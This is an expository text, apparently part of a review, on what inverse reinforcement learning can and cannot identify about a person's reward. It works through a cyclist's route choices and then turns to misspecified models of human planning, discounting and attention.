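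The record still rules out many sets of weights. Route B takes four minutes longer than Route A but has two fewer climbs, so a rider willing to add exactly two minutes to avoid each climb would choose the two routes equally often. This cyclist prefers A, so if they dislike delay at all, their trade-off ratio is below two minutes per climb.

The problem of many sets of weights fitting the same behaviour is older than inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal behaviour.

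### Constant and rescaled rewards

Someone whose reward is the same everywhere is indifferent, so any behaviour is optimal for them. An investigator who assumes only that people behave optimally can therefore never rule out indifference, no matter how many environments they observe the person in. Amin and Singh point out that no method can avoid this problem. An indifferent person might happen to behave exactly like someone with definite aims, so a method that always recognised indifference would sometimes misjudge the person with aims. Their definition of success requires a method to find the right reward only when the person is not indifferent.

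Strict optimality also permits absurd explanations. Cao and colleagues note that if a person always takes the same action in each state, any positive reward for that action and zero for all the others fits perfectly. Boltzmann-rational choice is more informative because it links how strongly a person prefers an option to how often they choose it. An indifferent cyclist would take A and B equally often, so a long record with 60 per cent on A rules out indifference.

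Under Boltzmann choice, behaviour still determines only the product of the weights and the rationality parameter β, so a careful rider with mild preferences and an erratic rider with strong ones can leave identical records. This remains true when riders plan ahead, because doubling every reward also doubles every future value, and halving β then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, lists this equivalence among the limits on what can be inferred from behaviour.

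The confound matters most when investigators compare people. Suppose that, with β set to 1 for everyone, a neighbour's fitted weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.6 per climb, while the cyclist's climb weight is −0.8. The neighbour would ride three extra minutes to avoid a climb and the cyclist only 1.6, so the neighbour minds hills more relative to riding time. Comparing the climb weights alone would suggest the opposite, but those weights depend on β and the trade-off ratios don't.

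### Potential shaping

A subtler ambiguity arises when added rewards cancel out along a route. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), called a potential, and each step from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. The total reward changes only by the destination's potential minus the starting point's. This change is the same for every route between them, so the best route stays the best.

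Suppose, for example, that the cyclist lives 20 metres above sea level and works at 50. The hill road rises to 110 metres and drops back, while the river road rises gently all the way, but both gain 30 metres overall. If an investigator lists "net height gained" as a feature of each street, with descents counting as negative, they can't learn its weight from rides to the office, or even whether the rider likes or dislikes gaining height. The number of climbs can still differ between the roads, because descents aren't subtracted from it.

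Shaping can also move a penalty from one moment to another. Suppose one street on the cyclist's way to work leads to a level crossing where the barrier is down on half of all mornings. The four-minute wait carries a penalty of 2 points, so the average penalty at the crossing is 1 point. A detour over a bridge takes two extra minutes and also carries a penalty of 1 point, so the cyclist uses each route half the time. Another rider doesn't mind waiting at the barrier but dislikes the cobbles on the crossing street by 1 point. The two riders' records match, and giving the closed barrier a potential of −2 turns the first rider's reward into the second's.

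The two riders would behave differently under a new timetable. If the barrier came down on only 10 per cent of mornings, the rider who hates waiting would lose 0.2 points by taking the crossing and would use it 69 per cent of the time. The rider who hates cobbles would still split the mornings evenly. Rawat and Rust state the general result that shaped rewards produce the same behaviour under the original transitions but can produce different behaviour under new ones.

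This is consistent with a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues, discussed by Cao and colleagues, that shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment if the added reward depends on the state the person actually reaches. In this example, the 2 points would be subtracted only on mornings when the barrier is down. The theorem does not cover a reward that depends only on the street, because that reward includes an average from the old timetable.

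### Features that always vary together

If the cyclist rides on flat roads at a steady 15 kilometres an hour, every kilometre takes four minutes. Weights of −0.5 per minute and 0 per kilometre then predict the same choices as weights of 0 and −2, or −0.25 and −1. The cyclist may care about time, distance or both, but the investigator can infer only the combined penalty of 2 points per kilometre. Traffic lights or an electric bicycle would make the time per kilometre vary. Until it varies, the investigator can drop one feature without making the predictions worse, but can't conclude that the cyclist doesn't care about it.

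### All the rewards that fit one policy

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open when none of these problems has been removed. They assume that the investigator knows the policy, the transitions, the discount factor γ and the entropy weight λ, which is 1/β in the choice formula. The decision-maker values future choices in the "soft" way. Let V(s) be the soft value of a state, λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with the sum over the available actions. The choice formula can then be written as

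λ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Substituting R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] for Q(s, a) and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Behaviour reveals the policy π but not the value function V. The theorem is that any function v that assigns a number to each state can take V's place. For every such v, the formula produces a reward for which the observed policy is optimal, in the soft sense, and v gives the values of the states, and every reward that fits the behaviour can be produced this way.

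At the cyclist's fork, with λ = 1 and the value of arriving at the office set to zero, the formula gives −0.51 + v for route A and −0.91 + v for route B. Setting v to −6.89 gives −7.4 and −7.8, which match the scores under weights of −0.5 and −0.8. Setting v to −0.49 gives −1.0 and −1.4, which match the scores of the rider who doesn't mind climbs.

A network of 100 junctions with three exits each has 300 rewards to find. The policy gives only two independent probabilities per junction, because the three exit probabilities add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free, one for each junction.

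Setting v to zero everywhere leaves R = λ ln π, which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator. It fits any record perfectly, but it describes a person who turns left at the mill only because they value turning left. The adversarial network trained on the cyclist's three routes learned exactly these rewards, −0.71, −1.11 and −1.71. Such a reward is a copy of the policy, so there is no more reason to expect it to work in another town than there is with behavioural cloning.

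*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the free numbers arise because choices depend only on differences in value between the actions in a state, so raising all of those values equally has no effect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem beyond finite lists of states and adds that rewards for situations the person never encounters are also free. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let the reward depend on an action's outcome too, which adds another way for rewards to differ without changing behaviour. For example, if the barrier is down on half of mornings, a rider might make the same choices whether they lose 2 points on those mornings or 1 point every morning.

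Economists commonly supply the one missing number per state by choosing an anchor action, an option in each state whose reward they treat as known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, associates this assumption with the classical identification result of Magnac and Thesmar (2002). An investigator might assume, for instance, that riding straight on is worth zero at every junction. All the other rewards then follow. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is not harmless. If some of the streets straight ahead are unpleasant, the model still fits perfectly, but the other rewards are wrong, and its predictions for new circumstances may be wrong too.

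### When linear weights are unique

Linear weights narrow the possibilities in a different way, because the reward has to be the same weighted sum of the listed features in every state. Suppose two sets of weights, w and w′, both fit a policy. Each satisfies the formula of Cao and colleagues with its own value function. Subtracting one version from the other removes the policy and leaves

(w − w′) · f(s, a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

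where f(s, a) is the list of features and v is the difference between the two value functions. With λ fixed, the weights are therefore identifiable exactly when no combination of the features can be written in the form on the right, apart from the empty combination with every coefficient zero.

This condition is easy to check on a street network where each turn always leads to the same street and the rider does not discount future rewards. The weights are ambiguous if some combination of features adds up to the same total on every route between the same two places. For routes A and B, minutes plus twice the climbs comes to 16. Adding 0.4 times this combination to the weights −0.5 and −0.8 gives −0.1 and 0, and changes both routes' scores by the same amount. On route C the combination comes to 18, which is why C makes it possible to tell the two sets of weights apart. Net height gained is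 30 metres on every route, so its weight can take any value without changing which route the rider prefers. For the steady rider on flat roads, minutes minus four times the kilometres is always zero, so the weights on time and distance cannot be separated.

Each additional feature requires another independent difference between routes. Determining two weights took three routes between home and the office, and determining 22 would take at least 23 such routes, or 22 independent differences spread over trips to several destinations.

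Weights can also be unique but wrong. Suppose route B passes a bakery worth 0.4 points to the cyclist, but the feature list omits bakeries. The cyclist now takes A and B equally often. The three routes still yield only one pair of weights, but the climb weight comes out as −1.0 instead of −0.8, because B is also the route with the fewest climbs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that omissions from the state can make a learned reward also reflect people's beliefs and constraints.

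### A second environment or a second discount factor

When the surroundings change, the investigator has a second policy to explain with the same reward. Each policy satisfies the formula with its own value function, so the two expressions for R(s, a) must be equal:

λ ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

Each action in each state gives one such equation, and each state has only two unknown values. The network of 100 junctions gives 300 equations for 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough, as they do before and after the new railway timetable.

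A second discount factor can have the same effect. The wait at the barrier comes one step after the choice of street, so a rider who gives the next step half weight would count the wait as an average loss of 0.5 points instead of 1. The cobbles come at once, so the rider would still count them as a loss of 1 point.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as square tables, T¹ₐ and T²ₐ, with a row and a column for every state. Let I be the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Put I − γ₁T¹ₐ beside I − γ₂T²ₐ, and stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

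rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent columns. There are 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and the shortfall of one corresponds to the constant that behaviour never reveals. If only the discount factor changes, the test compares the actions with one another. The differences between one action's transition table and each of the others, stacked up, must have rank |S| − 1, so the actions must have sufficiently varied consequences.

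In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35 every time, the rank the test requires. They also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares by comparing two versions of it. A step to a random neighbouring square replaced 40 per cent of moves in one version and 20 per cent in the other.

If part of the state changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, the full reward can't be identified, however many environments the investigator observes. For example, a cyclist may enjoy sunshine, but the sun shines on every route, so the investigator can't infer this from the cyclist's choice of route. Rolland and colleagues found the same problem in a standard model of company investment with 400 states, in which productivity drifts regardless of what the firm does. The rank was 552, below the 799 required to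 identify the full reward.

They then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment. The test for linear weights adds the features to the matrix as extra columns and requires a rank of 2|S| + d for d independent features, or one less if some combination of the features is constant. The investment model's matrix reached the full rank of 803, so the three weights could be recovered exactly.

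Passing such a test gives an investigator little idea of how much data they will need. Suppose the council replaces route C with a route D that has 10.2 minutes and 3 climbs. Routes A, B and D still fix both weights, but the estimate of the minute weight now depends entirely on the 0.2-minute difference between A and D. With 100 mornings, its standard error is about 1.2, compared with 0.14 when C was open. The investigator would need roughly 70 times as many mornings to get the same precision as before. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that when environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Errors in the transition probabilities matter too, and Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter version of their test for when those probabilities are only estimates.

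### Choosing what to observe

An investigator who can arrange the environment can narrow down the weights much further than one who waits for it to change. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the units of the reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the experiments were uninformative. They give the example of someone who always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. This person may find only x rewarding, or may also find another square, y, rewarding, but less so. Rearranging the maze shows that y is rewarding too. Another rearrangement shows that the person goes to y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away.

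Amin and Singh describe a two-stage procedure that finds the whole reward if the investigator can set the transitions freely. They assume that the person behaves optimally and that the reward depends only on the state.

1. Pair up the states, and in each one let the person either stay or move to its partner. Their decisions show which state in each pair is better. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.
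2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Raise or lower α until the person is nearly indifferent. This locates the state's reward between the two extremes.

The second stage tests all the states at once and halves the uncertainty each round, so ten rounds locate every reward to within about a thousandth of the range. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

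Real investigators have fewer options, so Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tried it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Using a single maze, the best of many variants of an earlier method still got some square wrong by more than 5 points on average. Choosing a series of mazes by the new rule was effective at identifying the rewards.

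The variety of environments matters more than their number. Suppose the cyclist moves to a town with a choice between 12 minutes with 2 climbs and 16 minutes with none. The trade-off is still four minutes against two climbs, so every rider who fitted the old record would take the shorter route 60 per cent of the time, and the investigator would learn nothing from the move. The earlier flat route of 12 minutes was informative because it offered a different trade-off, three fewer climbs for two more minutes.

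Cao and colleagues typically need only two environments, while Amin and Singh need a series, because they make different assumptions about choice. An optimal person's decision shows which option is better, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, so the frequencies of their choices also show the size of the difference. This makes somewhat erratic people easier to learn about, provided the assumed choice formula is right.

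### Several people and one reward

Many of these results are stated for two or more people. The theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns two agents with the same reward function, and Rolland and colleagues consider multiple experts. A common reward may be a fair assumption for robots built to the same specification, or for professionals with the same explicit goal. But a study of whether one person's weights transfer to another can't assume a common reward, because that presupposes that they do.

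Suppose an investigator observes the rider who doesn't mind climbs, with weights of −0.1 and 0, on routes A and B. The only other record comes from a neighbour with weights of −0.5 and −0.8, who chooses between the hilly route of 10 minutes and the flat one of 12. The first rider takes A 60 per cent of the time, and the neighbour takes the flat route 80 per cent of the time. If they share their weights, there are two equations for two unknowns:

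−4 w_min + 2 w_climb = 0.4

2 w_min − 3 w_climb = 1.4

The only solution is −0.5 and −0.8. It fits both records perfectly but wrongly attributes a dislike of hills to the first rider, and the investigator couldn't detect this error from the data.

More data from both riders might reveal a difference in their tastes. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no single reward fits both policies. When there are more equations than unknowns, a difference in tastes can make the equations contradict each other. However, a wrong model of how people choose can also produce a contradiction, so a failed fit doesn't prove that two people want different things.

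Rolland and colleagues suggest instead following one person who adapts as their environment changes. Different people then don't need to have the same weights, but the person's own weights must stay constant throughout.

### When an ambiguity is harmless

An investigator does not always need to know the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proposed judging each source of data by its intended use. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for that use. In Skalse and Abate's formal version, g(R) is the quantity of interest, such as a prediction or a best policy, and the data are good enough for computing g if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever R₁ and R₂ fit the same data.

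The table applies the definition to the cyclist whom the investigator has seen only on routes A and B.

| Question | Answer with weights −0.5 and −0.8 | Answer with weights −0.1 and 0 | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the cyclist take A next month? | 60% | 60% | Harmless |
| How often if roadworks add five minutes to both routes? | 60% | 60% | Harmless |
| How often if B becomes two minutes faster? | 35% | 55% | Harmful |
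| How many minutes is avoiding a climb worth? | 1.6 | 0 | Harmful |

Under the model, the answer is certain before the roadworks happen because they affect both routes equally. Rawat and Rust report similar results in economics, where some forecasts about untried policies hold for every reward that fits the data, while others depend on which of those rewards the economist picks.

Skalse and Abate show that, in a fixed environment, every reward that fits a person's complete policy ranks all possible policies in the same order if the person is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the ranking is correct even if the assumed rationality parameter is wrong. If the person always behaves optimally, the rewards that fit have the same best policies but may rank the rest differently. A cyclist who takes A every morning might have weights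 of −0.5 and −0.8, which make B the second choice, or −0.5 and −0.1, which make C the second choice. These weights would therefore lead to different predictions if A closed. None of these guarantees extends to an environment with different transitions or to a different discount factor.

Skalse and Abate also show that if a source of data is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything computed from it. If a cycling app records only each rider's most frequent route and discards the share of rides on each route, no later analysis of those records can recover how strongly the rider preferred that route.

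We don't need to know the scale of the weights to predict one person's choices or calculate their trade-off ratio. But the unknown scale is a problem for a council that can afford only one tunnel and wants to build it where it would spare riders the most displeasure. Two riders with the same trade-off ratio may care about hills to very different degrees, and the council cannot tell from their choices of route which of them cares more.

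## How assumptions about planning and error distort the weights

The calculations so far have assumed that the cyclist knows the roads, looks ahead to the end of the ride, and makes mistakes at the rate the Boltzmann formula predicts. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the model is misspecified. A fitting program still returns weights, but they may partly describe the cyclist's ignorance, haste or inattention.

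### A reward and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of a hidden reward R and a hidden planner p. The planner is the rule by which a person turns a reward into a policy, including all their skill, habits and biases. Even an investigator who knows the policy π perfectly has only one equation, p(R) = π, for two unknowns. Any reward can satisfy it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

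A cyclist who takes the river road may dislike hills and plan sensibly, or may love hills but plan so badly that they reliably avoid them. Observing the cyclist after a timetable change or road closure can resolve other ambiguities but may not resolve this one, because someone who consistently chooses the opposite of what they want may keep doing so in new conditions.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the wrong answers, even though the backwards planner sounds contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

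1. Applying a planner to a reward is a short operation that yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs the observed behaviour. Another gives 1 point for whatever the person does and nothing for anything else, and adds a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
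3. A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain much more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program.

The results about absurd pairs and reversed signs are proven, provided the programming language can briefly express operations like a change of sign. The claim that reasonable pairs are complex is a conjecture supported by evidence about human biases. But the sign reversal alone means that simplicity cannot distinguish a rider who loves hills from one who hates them.

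People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone, namely beliefs about which aims are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible. Boltzmann-rational choice is a strong assumption of this kind. Since an investigator has to assume something about planning, the practical question is how much a partly wrong assumption distorts the inferred weights.

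### A short-sighted rider with a distant goal

On Saturdays the cyclist can stop at a café by the fork or ride on to a viewpoint ten streets away. The café is worth 1 point to them and the viewpoint 6. But the cyclist has a discount factor of 0.8 per street, so at the fork the viewpoint counts for only 6 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.64 points. With β = 1, they choose the viewpoint on 41 per cent of Saturdays.

Suppose an investigator knows what the café is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. To explain the 41 per cent, the viewpoint's reward w must satisfy

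w × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.64, so w ≈ 0.71

The fit is perfect, but the cyclist appears to value the viewpoint less than the café, when in fact they value it six times as much. If a new path brought the viewpoint within two streets, the cyclist would go there on 94 per cent of Saturdays, but the investigator would predict 43 per cent.

Observing both distances would reveal the mistake. The two frequencies imply that the viewpoint counts for 0.64 points from ten streets away and 3.84 from two. Dividing the first by the second gives γ⁸ ≈ 0.17, so γ is 0.8 and the viewpoint is worth 6 points. This calculation works because the investigator has assumed a constant discount factor. But as Skalse and Abate note, a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and more gently after that.

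Even when the discount factor is correct, the cyclist's behaviour can't show whether their impatience is an error or part of what they want. If it is an error, a good adviser would encourage more trips to the viewpoint.

### Learning about the planner separately

An investigator can also study planning in a task where the reward is known. They could offer the cyclist cash for reaching targets at various distances, estimate a discount factor, and use it to interpret the Saturday rides. This works only if the cyclist wants the cash as much as the investigator assumes and plans a leisurely ride the same way as a paid one. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two steps and concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

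Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters cannot observe people's rewards directly. Even asking people what they want requires a model of how they answer. The researchers therefore simulated people whose rewards they knew, and gave them biases by changing how they calculated future value. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted or optimistic. Others had an illusion of control, and acted as if chance mattered less than it does.

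Chan and colleagues calculated the exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards in 20 random decision problems with ten states each, using the correct model of each bias. For every bias except one based on prospect theory, some strength of the bias made behaviour more informative about the reward than perfect rationality did. A perfectly rational person often does the same thing under several rewards. In a driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane however much they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, which reveals the preference.

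The advantage disappears if the investigator doesn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. They scored each inference by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Treating all 64 rewards as equally likely gives a log loss of ln 64, about 4.2. Inference with a wrong model can do worse because it can concentrate probability on the wrong rewards and leave the true one with less than 1 in 64.

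Models with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than models that assumed noisy rationality. Likewise, for the Saturday rides, an investigator who assumed a discount factor of 0.85 would infer that the viewpoint is worth 3.3 points. This is too low, but it correctly ranks the viewpoint above the café.

### How much error a wrong model can cause

Skalse and Abate study how far a person's real policy can depart from the assumed model before the conclusions about the reward become faulty, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the standard models. A wrong rationality parameter is tolerable if the reward is used to rank policies in a fixed environment, but a wrong discount factor can be much more serious. In the Saturday example, the wrong discount factor reversed the order of the two rewards and made the forecast for the new path wrong.

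Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, relate error in the inferred reward to error in the model of the person's behaviour. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's action to the modelled probability. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

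Hong and colleagues' first theorem concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, one can construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every state and under every reward, yet inferring their reward with the model gives a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person has an unusually strong preference for actions in extremely narrow bands around the recorded ones. The bands are too narrow to change the overall probabilities much, but they contain every recorded action. A real person's bias is unlikely to coincide with whatever data an investigator happens to collect, and Hong and colleagues consider the case improbable for much the same reason.

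They also prove a more encouraging result. On average over possible records,

squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers the situations the person encounters. The constant c is a minimum for how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the weights change. The theorem requires the weights to be identifiable and the curvature to be at least c for both the person and the model. This requirement can fail even for natural behaviour. In a small grid Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

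For linear weights and Boltzmann choice, the curvature c depends on how much the features vary across the options. If two routes barely differ, c is small and the theorem's error bound is large. The bound can also be very loose for a particular bias. Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. For the Saturday rider, their bound is 2,280, while the actual divergence at the fork is about 1.9. The theorems give reason to expect better models of people to yield better rewards, but they don't show that any particular model is good enough.

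In simulations by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also tested this with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign of a sudden failure. However, they pooled the ten players' flights into one model of human behaviour and inferred a single number, so the experiment is only weak evidence about inferring several weights or the weights of individual people.

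### Fixing the rationality parameter

Choices depend only on the product of the weights and β, so an investigator can estimate β only after fixing the units of reward some other way, such as with a known cash prize or a convention. If the investigator defines the minute weight as −1, the cyclist's weights of −0.5 and −0.8 become −1 and −1.6, and β becomes 0.5. A low estimate of β can reflect the person's carelessness, but it can also reflect whatever the model leaves out, including missing features and false beliefs.

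Many studies set β to 1 instead of estimating it. This doesn't affect the trade-off ratio for one person whose consistency never changes, but it can distort the ratio if consistency varies between situations. Suppose the cyclist is alert in the morning, with β = 1, and chooses between two flat roads that differ by two minutes. They take the quicker one 73 per cent of the time. In the evening they are tired, with β = 0.5, and choose between two equally quick roads, one with two climbs and one with none. They take the flat one 69 per cent of the time. With β fixed at 1 throughout, the fitted weights are −0.5 per minute and −0.4 per climb. The trade-off ratio is then 0.8 minutes per climb, half the true value, because the fixed β makes the tired cyclist's less consistent choices look like a weaker dislike of climbs.

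A default value for β can also make an investigator overconfident. In the divided town, where riders would accept either one extra minute or seven to avoid a climb, a newcomer's first trip on the river road raised the probability that they were a seven-minute rider from 50 to 89 per cent. That calculation assumed β = 1 and a minute weight of −1. If the town's riders had β = 0.2, a one-minute rider would take the river road on 40 per cent of mornings and a seven-minute rider on 69 per cent, so the correct probability after the first trip would be only 63 per cent.

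### What the person notices and knows

People can only choose between options they know about. Suppose a cyclist knows route A, with 10 minutes and 3 climbs, and route B, with 14 minutes and 1 climb, but has never heard of a canal path that takes 12 minutes and has no climbs. They take A on 60 per cent of mornings and B on 40 per cent, and never take the path. If the investigator's map includes the path, the fitted weights have to account for the cyclist never taking it. The fit keeps improving as the weights on both climbs and minutes become more positive, so a rider who dislikes hills and delay appears to like both. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic in some cases.

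A person may also know about something but fail to take it into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road. The picture C contains only some of the objects present, and the driver acts as if the others weren't there. The driver picks a picture with probability

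P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C))

V(s, π_C) is the real value of following the plan made from the picture C, |C| is the number of objects in the picture, and H is a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. A parked car at the side of the road takes attention without improving the plan, so a driver will usually leave it out of the picture.

In a small simulated driving task, hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 points and ends the drive. Two patches of ice carry no penalty but make the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. The best policy avoids both patches. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, and one with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. An investigator who assumed full attention would have to explain this risk-taking by the driver's reward function, for instance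 by concluding that the driver doesn't much mind crashing.

To see whether they could recover such biases, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with 125 trips over 25 road layouts. They estimated the bias about traffic cones more accurately than the bias about parked cars, because missing a parked car is penalized so heavily that the value of a good plan usually outweighs any tendency to ignore the car, and drivers with different biases behave similarly. They also applied the method to simulated drivers in real traffic scenarios. In every case, the reward was known and only the bias had to be inferred, whereas IRL usually makes an assumption about attention and infers the reward. The work doesn't solve the problem of inferring both together.

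Someone who is still learning a task has false beliefs, and correcting them can look like a change in weights. The rider with weights of −1 per minute and −4 per climb has a hill road that takes 20 minutes with one climb and a river road that takes 23 minutes. In the first month in town, the rider believes that the river road takes 26 minutes and uses it on only 12 per cent of mornings. An investigator who assumes that the rider knows the true time will infer a climb weight of −1. Once the rider has learned the true time, they take the river road on 73 per cent of mornings and the inferred weight becomes −4, even though their dislike of hills has not changed.

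Hong and colleagues simulated learners in Lunar Lander by stopping a program's training early. The reward error again shrank as the learner's behaviour approached the near-optimal behaviour the method assumed. Stopping training early only roughly imitates how people learn. Researchers often reduce the problem by discarding practice trials, but this doesn't help if people keep learning during the main task.

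### Planning depth that changes with the situation

How far ahead people plan may vary from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred a reward and a changing planning depth from people's behaviour in two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on foot. In the other, which used data from an earlier study, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway.

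The standard method in this comparison was Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL, which assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new method, state-conditional adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL), is run for each participant.

1. It trains four policies on one shared neural reward. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for crossing and from 12 to 24 for driving, where 12 steps last 2.4 seconds. A critic, a network that estimates future value, accounts for everything later.
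2. As in the standard method, a discriminator updates the reward, here by comparing an equal mixture of the four policies with the participant's real behaviour.
3. With the reward and policies frozen, a small network called a router learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation, so that the mixture predicts the participant's actions as well as possible.

Kim and colleagues tested the methods on road layouts and traffic scenarios excluded from the training data. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's action.

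| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, whole future | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, constant within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL, mixture varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL was more accurate than the standard method by about 10 percentage points for crossing and 9 for driving. Judging by the comparison with a constant mixture, letting the depth vary with the situation accounts for three of those points for crossing and four for driving. The rest came with limiting the depths and mixing several policies. The simulated pedestrians were also more realistic under SC-AIRL. They crossed successfully 8 percentage points more often than the real participants, compared with 27 points more often under the standard method.

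None of the reward-based methods predicted single actions as well as behavioural cloning. On the highway, participants left the controls alone 79.4 per cent of the time, so always guessing "do nothing" would match behavioural cloning and beat SC-AIRL. The gains are evidence that limited foresight is a better assumption within adversarial IRL, but they don't show that the inferred rewards are the participants' real ones.

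Changing the planning assumption had a moderate effect on the rewards. The correlation between a participant's rewards from SC-AIRL and from the standard method averaged about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. Repeating SC-AIRL on the same data with a different random start gave correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, so the two methods differed only slightly more than two runs of SC-AIRL did. However, individual differences could still change considerably with a correlation of 0.75, and both methods could share the same errors. For example, both added the same fixed collision penalties to the learned reward when training their policies.

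The inferred depths are harder to interpret. The critic estimates the value of everything beyond the explicit steps, and a perfect critic would give each action the same expected advantage at every depth. The inferred depth therefore partly reflects how much a policy relied on an imperfect estimate, and Kim and colleagues describe it as a proxy for foresight. The average participant's inferred depth fell near vehicles in the crossing task but rose near them on the highway.

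On the highway, the size of this shift was weakly reproducible, with participants' rankings in separate training runs correlating at only 0.17 to 0.28, depending on how long the router trained. After averaging three runs, Kim and colleagues found that drivers with larger shifts reported more motor impulsivity, with a correlation of 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for their scores in the game. In the crossing task, the correlation with impulsivity was weaker and not statistically significant. Participants whose depth varied less in this task reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. But simulations showed that a correlation of this size could arise from differences in people's overall mix of depths, even if nobody adjusted their depth to the situation.

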